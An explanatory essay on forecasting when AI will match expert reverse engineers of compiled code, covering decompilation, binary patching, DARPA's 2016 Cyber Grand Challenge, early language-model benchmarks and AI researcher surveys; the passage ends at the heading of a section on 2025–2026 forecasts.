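# Forecasting when AI will match expert reverse engineers on compiled code

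## What expert work on compiled programs requires

Reverse engineering is working out what a compiled program does, and how, without its source code. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions and data that a processor can run but almost nobody can read directly. Engineers reverse engineer binaries to repair old software whose source has been lost. Analysts do it to learn what a piece of malware does, or to look for flaws in products whose makers keep the source private. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a US government catalogue in which 46.5% of the flaws that attackers have used come from vendors that do not release source code.

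Researchers have spent decades automating parts of reverse engineering, and people have tried to predict when machines would do it as well as a skilled human. Reverse engineering involves more than reading code, and whether such a prediction came true depends on what the work includes.

### What compilation discards and what tools recover

A processor doesn't need names or comments, so the compiler drops the comments and replaces each variable with a register (one of the processor's few built-in storage slots) or a position in memory. A record such as a customer's name, age and balance becomes a sequence of bytes. Types mostly disappear too, so the file doesn't record whether four bytes hold a number, text or an address, though the instructions that use them give hints. Loops and if-statements become comparisons and jumps. Function names can survive as symbols, but vendors often strip them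 before release.

Compilers also rearrange code to make it faster. One common method is inlining, which copies the body of a small function into each place that calls it. The function can then disappear as a separate unit, though its behaviour remains inside its callers, as *Locate, Then Reason* (2026) points out. The same source code also produces quite different binaries under different compilers and settings. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 246 papers on AI for binary analysis, treats the loss of information as irreversible.

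Three kinds of tool recover some of the information lost in compilation. A disassembler turns the bytes back into a list of instructions. Even this requires inference, because on many processors instructions vary in length and data can sit in the middle of code. *AI for Binary Code Reverse Engineering* (Tan, 2025) lists what has to be worked out next: where each function begins and ends, where each jump or call can lead, how data moves between registers and memory, and what types the data had. A decompiler attempts all of this and prints something that looks like C, with invented names such as "v4". A debugger runs the program, pauses it and shows the actual contents of memory. Its output is fact rather than a guess like the decompiler's, but it covers only that run.

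Decompiled code can be good enough to read and still be wrong. In *SCRIBE*, Dai, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2026) decompiled functions from a large set of test programs. They recompiled each function individually, put it back into its binary and ran the program's tests. With only syntax repaired, 66.2% of functions passed when decompiled with the commercial tool Hex-Rays, and 43.3% when decompiled with the free tool Ghidra. In one failure, Hex-Rays rendered a single 64-byte record as seven separate arrays. The logic still read correctly, but the compiler laid the arrays out in a different order, and the next function, which expected one continuous record, received only its first four bytes in the right state.

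In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 practitioners re-enact a recent job, which had originally taken from several hours to weeks. Rather than reading the binary from top to bottom, the practitioners began with an overview of the program and used it to choose which parts to scan. They then formed hypotheses, tested them, often by running the code, and repeated the process. Experience helped throughout, partly because it let them recognise patterns. For example, a request for secure random numbers next to a lot of bit-shifting suggests cryptography, so an expert can suspect it without reading every line. The study shows a range of methods but cannot rank them, because it covered only 16 people, who chose which jobs to re-enact.

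### The steps of a binary patch

Binary patching means changing a program's behaviour by editing the binary, usually to fix a flaw when nobody can rebuild the program from source. *Rapidly Patching Legacy Software Vulnerabilities in Mission-Critical Systems* (2019), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes engineers who work out the binary's structure, write and apply the patch by hand, and then analyse and test the result by hand.

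The engineer generally starts by finding the code responsible for the fault. The fixed program may differ from the faulty one by only a handful of instructions, so the code to find may be small. The engineer then decides what the code should do instead and fits the new instructions into a file in which every byte already has a place. Finally, the engineer tests that the fault is gone and that everything else still works.

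One input is usually enough to confirm that a patch has removed the fault, but there is no clear point at which to stop checking that the rest of the program still works. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the test suites they relied on may not cover everything a program does. DARPA made the same complaint in 2019, when it said that hand-made patches come with "minimal assurances" about the rest of the system, and it responded with a research programme called Assured Micropatching. According to DARPA's *AMP* page, the programme aims to produce patches that change as few bytes as possible and come with proofs that the original functions survive, which should cut testing and deployment from months to days. DARPA (2025) reports that the programme produced such patches, with proofs, for known flaws in embedded systems. This is the agency's account of its own programme, but it does show that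 DARPA thought testing and deployment took up much of the time.

### A one-byte repair

Suppose a C program copies a user's name into a space of 64 bytes. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so the name can have at most 63 characters, and the program should reject any length of 64 or more. The programmer mistakenly wrote a check that rejects only lengths greater than 64.

On an x86 processor, the family found in most PCs, the compiled check is an instruction that compares the length with 64, followed by a conditional jump to the code that rejects the name. The short form of the jump takes two bytes, one for the condition and one for the distance to the target. Intel's *Instruction Set Reference* lists 7F as the first byte for "jump if greater" and 7D for "jump if greater or equal". Changing 7F to 7D makes the program reject a length of 64, as it should. The instruction stays the same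 length, so the distance is still correct and nothing else in the file moves.

Anyone with an editor for raw bytes can do that in seconds, but knowing that it is the right edit is harder. If all byte values were equally common, a 500-kilobyte file would contain about 2,000 bytes with the value 7F, most of them unrelated to a length check. The compiler may also have arranged the test the other way round, so that the program jumps to the code that accepts the name. The edit is then from 7E ("less or equal") to 7C ("less").

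The jumps 7F and 7D treat the two numbers as signed, meaning that they can be negative. Lengths cannot be negative, and x86 has a separate pair of jumps for unsigned numbers. The lecture slides *Conditional Jumps* describe this pair, "above" and "above or equal", which have the bytes 77 and 73. An expert who finds 7F in a length check will therefore wonder whether a negative value could reach it, since a negative number passes both the faulty test and the corrected one. If one could, the one-byte edit would fix the boundary but leave a second fault in place.

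The expert has to examine the rest of the program with the same care. If the compiler inlined the check, other copies of it remain unrepaired. If another part of the program passes the same code a 64-byte block with no closing zero, the repair breaks a feature that used to work. Testing names of 63, 64 and 65 characters would reveal neither problem. To find them, the expert has to know what calls the code and why.

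### When the fix needs more bytes

Often the check is missing altogether, and the repair has to add instructions. Instructions are packed end to end, and jumps and many references to data store a distance instead of a fixed address, so inserting even two bytes shifts whatever follows and makes some of those distances wrong. *Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) gives an example for ARM processors, which are common in routers and cameras. A transplanted jump ends up too far from its target for the two-byte form of the instruction, so it needs the four-byte form. The extra two bytes push the following instructions along, and a nearby instruction that loads data would read from the wrong place unless the patcher corrected its offset too.

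One way to patch a compiled program is to fit the new code into the space the old code occupied. In November 2017 Microsoft shipped a repaired version of Equation Editor, a component of Office dating from 2000. Kolsek (2017), in *Did Microsoft Just Manually Patch Their Equation Editor Executable?*, concluded that somebody had edited the binary by hand, because every function in a file of over 500 kilobytes was still at its old address, and no compiler would produce that result after changes to the source. The repair needed a new five-byte instruction in two places. In one, the patcher made room by keeping a value in a register instead of in memory. In the other, the patcher used the five bytes taken up by a redundant jump, perhaps left over from an earlier manual edit. Elsewhere the patcher replaced a fast copying routine with a slower, shorter one to make room for length checks. None of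 these tricks carries over automatically to the next patch, as 0patch's *Micropatching Brings The Abandoned Equation Editor Back To Life* pointed out a few weeks later. 0patch sells a competing method, but the point still holds.

The alternative is a detour, which places the new code elsewhere and overwrites part of the old code with a jump to it. On x86 the jump takes at least five bytes, according to *MallocSan* (2026), so it displaces existing instructions, and the new code has to perform their functions too.

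*SCRIBE* offers some evidence that fitting a change into a compiled program can be hard even when the change itself is understood. The tool recompiles decompiled code while keeping the original memory layout fixed, and adds a detour when the new function is too long. Dai and colleagues gave 18 people three flaws to patch, each once with the tool and once without, with 30 minutes per attempt. Without it, 2 of 54 attempts succeeded; with it, all 54 did. Three language models from 2025 went from 0 of 27 to 27 of 27. All the people and models received the flawed function already decompiled, plus the fix as it looked in the original source, so most of the work of finding the flaw and deciding how to fix it was already done. The attempts without the tool also don't measure how well experts edit bytes directly, because participants had to recompile raw decompiler output and many were not reverse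 engineers. In those attempts, both people and models tended to write a correct fix first, see the test fail because of the decompiler's errors, and abandon the fix for worse ones.

### Four meanings of "reliably at expert level"

A forecast that AI will reliably do this work at expert level could mean that a system solves a task at least once in several tries, solves it every time, can identify which of its answers is right, or matches a skilled human's time and quality. AI could reach these milestones years apart.

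Success in several tries has a standard measure, pass@k. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a system solves on a single attempt, and pass@4 the share that it solves in at least one of four attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual way of estimating it. Run each task n times, count the c correct attempts, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures; averaging the result over tasks gives the score. A system that solves every task on exactly one of four attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of 100%.

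Solving a task every time is much harder than solving it once. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 office tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of single attempts. It solved 89.35% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.93% all 20 times. If it had had a 51.70% chance of success on every task, it would have solved only about two in a million all 20 times, so its average must combine some tasks it solves reliably with many it solves erratically. Models with similar averages can also differ widely in reliability. Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 percentage points on single attempts and by 30 on tasks solved all 20 times. These numbers may not carry over to compiled programs, but there too, a model's average success rate would not show how many tasks it can solve every time.

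A system that succeeds only sometimes is still useful if it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call this predictability and measure it separately from accuracy and consistency. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. They also ask whether its confidence is higher on its successes than on its failures, which would let a user decide which answers to accept. Benchmarks rarely require this, because a checker decides instead. In SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test that Spence and colleagues built, a private grader picks the right answer out of four, but a user with an unfamiliar binary has no such grader. Checking a patch is even harder, because no test confirms that nothing else broke.

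Judging whether AI matches an expert's time and quality requires a human baseline, which is hard to set when jobs take anywhere from hours to weeks. Forecasts based on time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, address time but rely on each task's existing checker for quality. A checker can miss part of an expert's work. In the Equation Editor repair, Kolsek counted six length checks that the patcher had added in two functions, and only one of them blocks the flaw that outsiders had reported. A test for that flaw alone would have given full marks to a patch with just that one check.

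Most dated forecasts use general coding, security contests or task length as proxies, and they seldom mention binary patching. A coding test normally comes with the source code, a contest puzzle comes with a checker, and a trend in task length combines many kinds of work into one number. Research on AI for binaries has a similar gap. *SoK* sorts its 246 papers into 22 types of task, none of which is writing a patch. The closest type, deciding whether a binary already contains a known patch, accounts for four papers.

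## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and patching by automatic search

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge required machines to find and patch flaws in binaries without source code or human help. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Mayhem, a system built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million (DARPA, 2016). Xandra, from a team called TECHx, came second, and Mechanical Phish, built by researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came third.

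Each machine attacked its opponents' copies of a program while defending its own. DARPA gave each team 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018). An air gap kept the teams from accessing their own systems. The final had 82 challenges spread over 95 rounds of at least five minutes each. Each challenge consisted of one or more programs that no entrant had seen before.

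### How the scoring treated patches

It is easy to stop an attack by breaking the program under attack, so DARPA made teams pay for bad patches. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, the Santa Barbara team's own account, gives the rule. For each challenge in each round, a team scored

availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 for a broken program to 100 for one that worked as well and as fast as the original. Security was 2 if no opponent broke into the team's copy that round, and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents whose copies the team broke into. Because the three scores were multiplied, a team that launched no attacks earned at most 200 points a round for a program that nobody broke into, and at most 100 if somebody did.

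Installing a patch took the program offline for one round, in which it scored zero, and losses of speed or function lowered its score in later rounds. DARPA did not penalize the first 5% of extra running time, 5% of extra memory or 20% of extra file size, but it kept the penalties beyond those limits secret. A patch that stopped every attack but halved availability would earn 50 × 2 = 100 points, the same as leaving the flaw unpatched. In the qualifying round, one of the teams that crashed the most programs missed the final because its patches performed too poorly.

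In tests before the final, under 2% of Mechanical Phish's patches had broken a program or slowed it too much. In the final, it produced patches for 78 of the 82 challenges but had to withdraw 17 of them, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it down.

Team Shellphish later calculated that an entrant that did nothing would have scored 255,678 points. Mayhem won with 270,042, less than 6% more, and five of the seven finalists scored below the do-nothing figure. The calculation may slightly overstate the idle entrant's score, since teams might have held back some attacks on programs that every opponent had patched. Even so, the ranking is poor evidence of how well the machines analysed programs, because it depended so much on when they patched. Mayhem won despite failing midway through the final and making its last successful attack in round 49. It had patched only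 ten programs, so it lost few points to downtime. Team Shellphish estimated that Mechanical Phish would have won if it had patched only the programs it had already attacked.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

All seven machines used fuzzing, running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to Team Shellphish, every finalist used the same free fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop. It changes existing inputs at random and keeps any that make the program run code it has not run before. It then changes those inputs further, so the search gradually gets deeper into the program. The fuzzer doesn't need to know what the program is for, because crashes are easy to detect automatically, but it can easily miss flaws that don't cause one. In the earlier example of the faulty length check, a 64-character name makes the program write a single zero byte too far, and the program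 may keep running normally.

Fuzzing also struggles with narrow conditions. If a program continues only when four bytes of input match one particular value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. Symbolic execution can get past such a check by treating the input as an unknown, x, and recording the condition that x must meet at each branch. If reaching some point requires 3x + 7 = 52, a constraint solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) returns x = 15, which is an input that reaches that point. Symbolic execution struggles when a program has too many possible routes. Each yes-or-no branch can double the number of routes, so 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion.

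The leading teams combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Mechanical Phish ran its fuzzer continuously and used symbolic execution only along paths the fuzzer had already identified, to find inputs that would branch onto new paths. Brumley (2018), who runs ForAllSecure, says in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that fuzzing uncovered 67% of the flaws Mayhem found and symbolic execution 33%. He adds that symbolic execution had often first brought the fuzzer to the right part of the program.

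Finding a crash was easier than turning it into a working attack. Mechanical Phish found promising crashes in over 40 programs but produced attacks for only 15, which was still more than any other finalist. Bugs in its own code explain part of the shortfall. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also point out that human attackers often use other features of a program to prepare its memory before triggering a flaw. Their system could not do this, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to find a crash with the memory already prepared.

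### Patches without a diagnosis

A person repairing the faulty length check has to find it and know what it should do instead. Mechanical Phish skipped both steps and added the same defences to every program, whether or not it had found a flaw there. One defence protected return addresses, which are stored in memory and tell the processor where to resume when a function finishes. Attackers often try to overwrite them. Mechanical Phish rewrote programs to keep these addresses encrypted, so that an overwritten one would decrypt to nonsense. Functions return in much the same way in nearly every program, so the method doesn't depend on what a particular program does.

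The overlong name would still overflow its space, and the program might well crash. That was acceptable in the final, where a patch only had to stop an attacker from taking control or reading secret data, but a crash is still a failure for the owner of a real server.

After adding general defences, Mayhem could insert a safety check where a known crash occurred. It also generated tests from the original program, replayed them on several candidate patches and used the results to choose a patch. This was a search over patches, with automatic tests as the checker. The tests could catch a broken feature only if at least one of them used that feature.

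### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Teams in such contests break into programs to obtain secret strings that prove they succeeded, and in this one they also defended their own copies of the programs. The organisers had adopted the format of DARPA's contest so that its winning machine could take part.

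Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points. The winning team, PPP, scored 113,555, and the team in 14th place scored 73,368. Brumley calls Mayhem competitive and notes that it was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days. But if the organisers copied the scoring along with the format, Mayhem would have earned many of its points from programs that nobody broke into, so its closeness to 14th place is weak evidence of its ability. Brumley, who also mentored PPP, recounts an incident that is better evidence. The human players suspected a line of code but could not work out how to attack it, and Mayhem, which could track the program's state precisely, produced a working attack.

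The Santa Barbara team had also qualified for the human contest, and it ran Mechanical Phish alongside its players. The machine recorded what the players typed into each program and used it as starting material for its own search. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that, with this help, Mechanical Phish found more than half of the combined team's total flaws. People were good at reaching the deeper parts of a program, where the machine could then try variations effectively.

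### How much the simplified environment explains

DARPA had made the task easier than real work, which may have made automation look closer than it was. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA created for the contest. DECREE had no stored files and only seven system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. Linux has more than 300. Most programs in the qualifying round were small, nearly all were compiled without optimisation, and only a few were obfuscated. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time.

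Mechanical Phish's preferred way to patch a program was to disassemble the whole binary, insert new code and reassemble it, with detours as a fallback. This required distinguishing addresses from ordinary data, and a single mistake could break the program. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that small, self-contained programs made this much easier. They also say that their method doesn't guarantee safety and that they would not expect satisfactory results on large or complex binaries.

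Automatic search works less well for finding flaws than for patching them, but it can evidently find them in ordinary software. In a separate study that Brumley describes, Mayhem examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a free operating system based on Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs but produced only 250 attacks that would let somebody run commands on the machine.

The human teams at DEF CON played on the same simplified platform as Mayhem and still won, so the platform cannot explain the result. The programs, however, were different. A speaker on ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* recalled around 100 programs in DARPA's final, most of them easy or of medium difficulty, and perhaps a dozen at DEF CON, where the competition was harder. Technical problems also hurt Mayhem, so its last place may understate what it could do. The simplified platform mainly hid the difficulty of patching large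 programs on real operating systems, but experts were also ahead on small programs when those were hard enough.

### Predictions around 2016

Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, was optimistic about the long run and cautious about the first machines. In December 2014 he predicted that a machine would "soon" win the world series of hacking (Nextgov, *Why Even the Best Hackers Could Soon be Outsmarted by Machines*, 2014). The hackers Defense One (2015) interviewed at DEF CON the following August were all confident it would take years. In *Machine vs. Machine*, a talk on the contest's first year, Walker said the first generation of systems would not be able to compete meaningfully with expert analysts. Just before Mayhem faced the human teams, he told DARPA's press office that any finish except last place "would be shocking".

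The cautious forecasts were right. The forecast of "soon" had no date, so nobody can score it properly, but no machine repeated the experiment in the next few years. After the 2016 contest, the security writer Bruce Schneier guessed that machines would routinely beat humans in about a decade, because the underlying technologies would keep improving while people stayed much the same. Five years later, in *AIs as Computer Hackers*, he wrote that he no longer knew whether the prediction was on track and found it inexplicable that DARPA had never repeated the event.

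Extra computing power alone was unlikely to close the gap. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws again, but finding more flaws in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines for each new one. If one more flaw takes twice as many machines, ten more take 1,024 times as many. Very few inputs trigger the flaws that remain after a long search, so most of the extra effort goes into rediscovering what the fuzzer has already found.

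Böhme and Falk simulated these enormous fleets of computers by recording ordinary fuzzing runs and dividing the times. This assumes that machines could share their discoveries instantly, so real fleets would do somewhat worse. The result also applies only to a given fuzzer, and a better search method could find flaws that the old one would almost never reach.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, compared a simple fuzzer with the people who report flaws to companies for rewards. In their model the number of new flaws found per week after t weeks is

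R = C × t^(−α)

where C sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly discoveries dry up. If α is above 1, the total approaches a ceiling however long the search continues. If it is below 1, the total keeps growing. Lohn and Jackson took α to be between 2 and 4 for the fuzzer and about 0.4 for the people. With their starting rates of 85.5 and 6, and α = 3 for the fuzzer, the formula gives about 43 flaws from week one onwards for the fuzzer, ever, and about 97 for the people in the first year alone. The figures come from different software, and a crowd of people is not much like one fuzzer, so the totals are only illustrative. The model does show why a machine could be far faster than people at first and still fall behind them.

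### What DARPA and the finalists did next

The finalists' systems became tools for experts. According to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*, a summary of a press report, the Pentagon later gave ForAllSecure a $45 million contract to look for flaws in military software with Mayhem, but Brumley described it as an assistant that would make human experts more productive. Another competitor, Trail of Bits, adapted its system for commercial code audits (Goodman and Dinaburg, *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, 2018). Ten years after the contest, the survey *SoK* found that practical reverse engineering still relied heavily on human experts to reconcile incomplete and ambiguous evidence.

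DARPA brought people back in with CHESS (Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security), a program it announced in 2018. OODA Loop's *Human AI Augmentation is the Future of Cyberdefense* (2018) called it a natural successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. In 2019 DARPA started Assured Micropatching, which left out the search for new flaws and focused on providing assurance for patches, which those of 2016 had lacked.

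When DARPA returned to fully automatic repair with the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, it supplied the source code. This suited the aim of protecting open-source software, but it also removed most of the reverse engineering. An AIxCC system could read the original names and types, edit the source and recompile it, without having to fit a patch into an existing binary. A good result in AIxCC is therefore evidence that machines can find and repair flaws in source code, but only weak evidence that they can do the same with a compiled program.

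## 2022 to 2024: first tests of language models and early expert surveys

The machines of 2016 looked for crashes, which did not require working out what a program was for. A large language model, by contrast, can answer questions about code in words after being trained to predict the next piece of text across enormous amounts of writing, including source code. By 2022 such models could explain ordinary source code fairly well, and researchers began to test whether they could do the same with decompiled code.

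### Codex and the true/false quiz

Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Pop Quiz! Can a Large Language Model Help With Reverse Engineering?*, tested Codex, an OpenAI model specialised in code. They asked it what programs were for, what they could do, and which variable names and values mattered, including in decompiled code. A true/false format let them mark the answers automatically. Codex answered 72,754 of 136,260 questions correctly, or 53.4%. On the main true/false quiz it scored 49.7%, about the same as random guessing. They concluded that language models were promising but not yet ready to reverse engineer programs without extra training or worked examples.

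This result was soon out of date. Two years later, *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models (GPT-4) in Binary Reverse Engineering* (2024) tested GPT-4, a newer OpenAI model, on basic code explanation and then on malware analysis. GPT-4 was good at general code explanation but inconsistent on detailed technical and security questions. The two studies used different questions, so the improvement can't be measured exactly, but GPT-4 was evidently of some use to an analyst, which a model scoring at chance is not. By October 2026, models had solved nearly all of SRE-Bench.

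### Training a model to decompile

In *LLM4Decompile*, Tan, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked models for C code that runs, which is easier to check than an explanation. They took C functions from a public collection of five million, compiled each at four levels of optimisation, and trained models to reproduce the source from the machine instructions. To score an answer, they recompiled the model's C code and ran it against the original function's tests.

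The tests used two sets of functions. One had 164 small programming problems that depend only on C's standard library, and the other had 5,000 functions from real projects on GitHub. The table gives the share of functions that passed, averaged over the four optimisation levels. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

| System | Small problems | Real functions |
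|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion), before the new training | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| LLM4Decompile (6.7 billion) | 45.4% | 18.0% |
| Ghidra alone | 20.1% | not tested |
| Ghidra, corrected by GPT-4o | 35.2% | not tested |
| Ghidra, corrected by the best LLM4Decompile model (22 billion) | 64.2% | not tested |

The models did best when they corrected Ghidra's output instead of starting from raw instructions. Some of that gain probably came from fixing syntax errors, which are common in Ghidra's output. When Dai and colleagues fixed only the syntax, on a different set of programs, 43.3% of Ghidra's functions passed.

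The models did much worse on optimised code, which is what vendors normally ship. The 6.7-billion-parameter model passed 68.1% of the small problems when they were compiled without optimisation and 37.2% at the highest optimisation setting. Obfuscation that disguises the order in which a program does things lowered scores further. A model of the same size that corrected Ghidra's output scored 52.7% without obfuscation, 5.2% with one basic form of it and 11.6% with another. Tan and colleagues took this as reassurance that their models would not help people copy protected software. But they tested small models making one attempt each, so the result gives little reason to expect the same of later systems.

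The scores are now out of date. Tan and colleagues treated GPT-4o as an upper bound on what language models could do, which was reasonable for about a year. Their models also had to produce a whole function in one pass, without seeing compiler errors and trying again. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) still describes one-pass generation as dominant in decompilation research, and proposes feeding errors back to the model so that it can correct them. In 2024, Tan and colleagues had already mentioned an earlier system that used error messages in this way and got over 75% of the functions decompiled by a commercial tool to run.

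### BinMetric's six tasks

*BinMetric*, by Shang, Chen and colleagues, covered more of a reverse engineer's job. It tested 12 models on 1,000 questions based on 20 open-source C projects, including OpenSSL, SQLite and FFmpeg. The benchmark appeared in 2025, but the strongest model tested was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results show what AI could do two years before publication.

| Task | Questions | Scored by | GPT-4 | Average of 12 models |
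|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a function call | 70 | text overlap | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Decompile a function | 250 | code similarity | 26.0 | 22.1 |
| Recover a function's name and types | 250 | text overlap | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| Summarise a function | 250 | text overlap | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Identify the kind of algorithm | 80 | accuracy | 83.8% | 53.2% |
| Write assembly code from a description | 100 | passing tests | 1% | 0.75% |

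The scores in the first four rows are hard to interpret because they measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text. A model loses marks for calling a function "copy_username" when the programmer called it "set_name", even though both names fit the function. ChatGPT wrote the reference texts for the summaries and people reviewed them, so a high score there partly reflects similarity to ChatGPT's writing.

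Scoring decompiled code by its resemblance to the source code misses most of what matters, which is whether the code works. On this measure in BinMetric, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder scored 21.4, and the LLM4Decompile model of about the same size, which is built on DeepSeek-Coder, scored 23.0. When Tan and colleagues ran code that a similar pair of models had decompiled from different functions, the scores were 0% and 45.4%.

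The last two rows are more informative. GPT-4 could usually say whether a function was sorting, searching or encrypting, which is the kind of recognition Votipka and colleagues saw experts rely on. But it could hardly write assembly code, the human-readable form of machine instructions. Of its 100 programs, 11 compiled and one passed its tests. CodeLlama-7B, which had seen assembly code in training, got 68 to compile, but none worked. The best of the 12 models wrote four working programs.

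Writing new instructions is one step in binary patching, and this task came closer to patching than anything else in these early tests. The conditions were harsh, though, because each model got one worked example and one attempt, and saw no compiler error messages. For four of the other five tasks, the prompt told the model not to explain its answer. Shang and colleagues decided against letting models reason step by step, citing limits on text length, cost, and doubts that it would help. Later models reason at length before they answer, and by early 2026 researchers were testing agents that could run tools on a binary and respond to the results.

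### The reasons for expecting slow progress

Researchers in this period found several obstacles but mostly didn't say how long each would last. Some were limits of the models then available, and others would apply to any language model, or to any reader of a binary.

The shortage of training data was specific to this period. Shang and colleagues attributed the weak results on assembly partly to a lack of specialist knowledge, and noted that training datasets rarely include decompiled code. But a compiler can produce as many pairs of source and machine code as developers need. Tan and colleagues trained a model that had scored zero on the small problems for 61 days on eight graphics processors, after which it could decompile 45.4% of them.

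Their experiments also partly support the sceptics. A model trained only on functions that compile but cannot run by themselves passed 37.5% of the small problems and 6.8% of the real functions. One trained only on runnable functions passed 23.8% of the small problems and 26.7% of the real functions. Each did better on the test that looked more like its training data, so the models seem to have learned a fairly narrow skill from manufactured examples.

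The difficulty with long inputs was also mostly a limit of the models of the time. Codex could process only a small amount of text at once, and Shang and colleagues discarded functions that were too long for their models. On the remaining functions, models scored 6% lower on the longer ones, but long functions are also harder for people, so the drop doesn't show that length itself was the problem. A whole program would not have fit into any of these tests, but experts don't read whole programs, and an agent that can choose which function to open next doesn't have to either.

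The names lost in compilation cannot be recovered, and a human expert who opens the same stripped file lacks them too. Whether models depend on names more than people do therefore matters for a forecast of when AI will match that expert, but the early tests lacked the human baseline needed to compare the two. In 2026, researchers measured how removing symbols affects models.

Tan and colleagues' only claim about language models in general was that the models cannot process binary data directly, because they learn from text. Even if that is right, it matters little in practice, because a disassembler turns the data into text. Tan and colleagues used one, and people need one too.

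The objection that has held up best is that language models give false explanations confidently. Pearce and colleagues saw this with Codex. Tan and colleagues show GPT-4o decompiling a function that compares the numbers in a list. Its version looked plausible but treated the list as a two-dimensional grid, so it would not have worked. This problem seems to follow from how language models work, since a wrong account of a function can read as naturally as a right one. The harm depends on whether anything checks the answer. Running GPT-4o's version against a test exposes the mistake at once, but if the model had only described the function in words, an analyst would have had to go back to the instructions to notice. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues later observed 24 novices and 24 experts for a total of over 109 hours of reverse engineering, and found both benefits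 and harms from language models.

### What AI researchers predicted

AI Impacts, a research group, helped run surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do particular tasks. For each task, respondents gave three dates, each with a probability that machines would be able to do the task by then. The organisers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The median forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

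*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) lists the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, none of which involved compiled code or security flaws. The closest task was writing short, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting a list, given a description of the result and a few examples. The 36 people who answered that question gave a median forecast of 8.2 years, or 2024. In 2021, Codex was writing short Python functions from descriptions, so the forecast was probably about three years too late.

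Across all 32 tasks, the 2016 respondents did reasonably well at first. Levermore (2023) judged that they had expected nine of the milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, so they did only modestly better than someone who knew nothing. But their score would have been worse if they had put every date 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29).

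The 2022 survey asked about the same 32 tasks with minor wording changes, so it also had none on compiled code or security flaws. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and 39 tasks. One new task was to find and fix a security flaw in open-source software with more than 100,000 users, given a one-sentence instruction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) name the six tasks whose medians were more than ten years away. The security task is not among them, so its median was 2033 or earlier. Respondents also gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a website that takes payments from scratch by 2028, which was another new task.

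Both forecasts look too cautious, or at best safe. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. Coding agents could build a payment site before the end of 2026. By 2025, entrants in AIxCC had found and patched flaws in open-source software without human help.

But the security task, like AIxCC, came with source code. No task in the three surveys closely resembles understanding or patching a binary, so none of the medians can serve as a forecast for either.

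The surveys imply a very loose upper limit, because they also asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and that has to include reverse engineering. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. If the 2023 respondents were consistent, they gave AI at least an even chance of matching expert reverse engineers by 2047. But there is reason to doubt their consistency. The median date for machines doing every task was 34 years away when the organisers asked for the chance of success by given years, and 17 years away when they asked for the year at given chances. A similar question about automating all occupations produced a median of 2116. Respondents named jobs in computing and mathematics more often than any other kind when asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated.

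## 2025 to May 2026: forecasts from task length and how they fared

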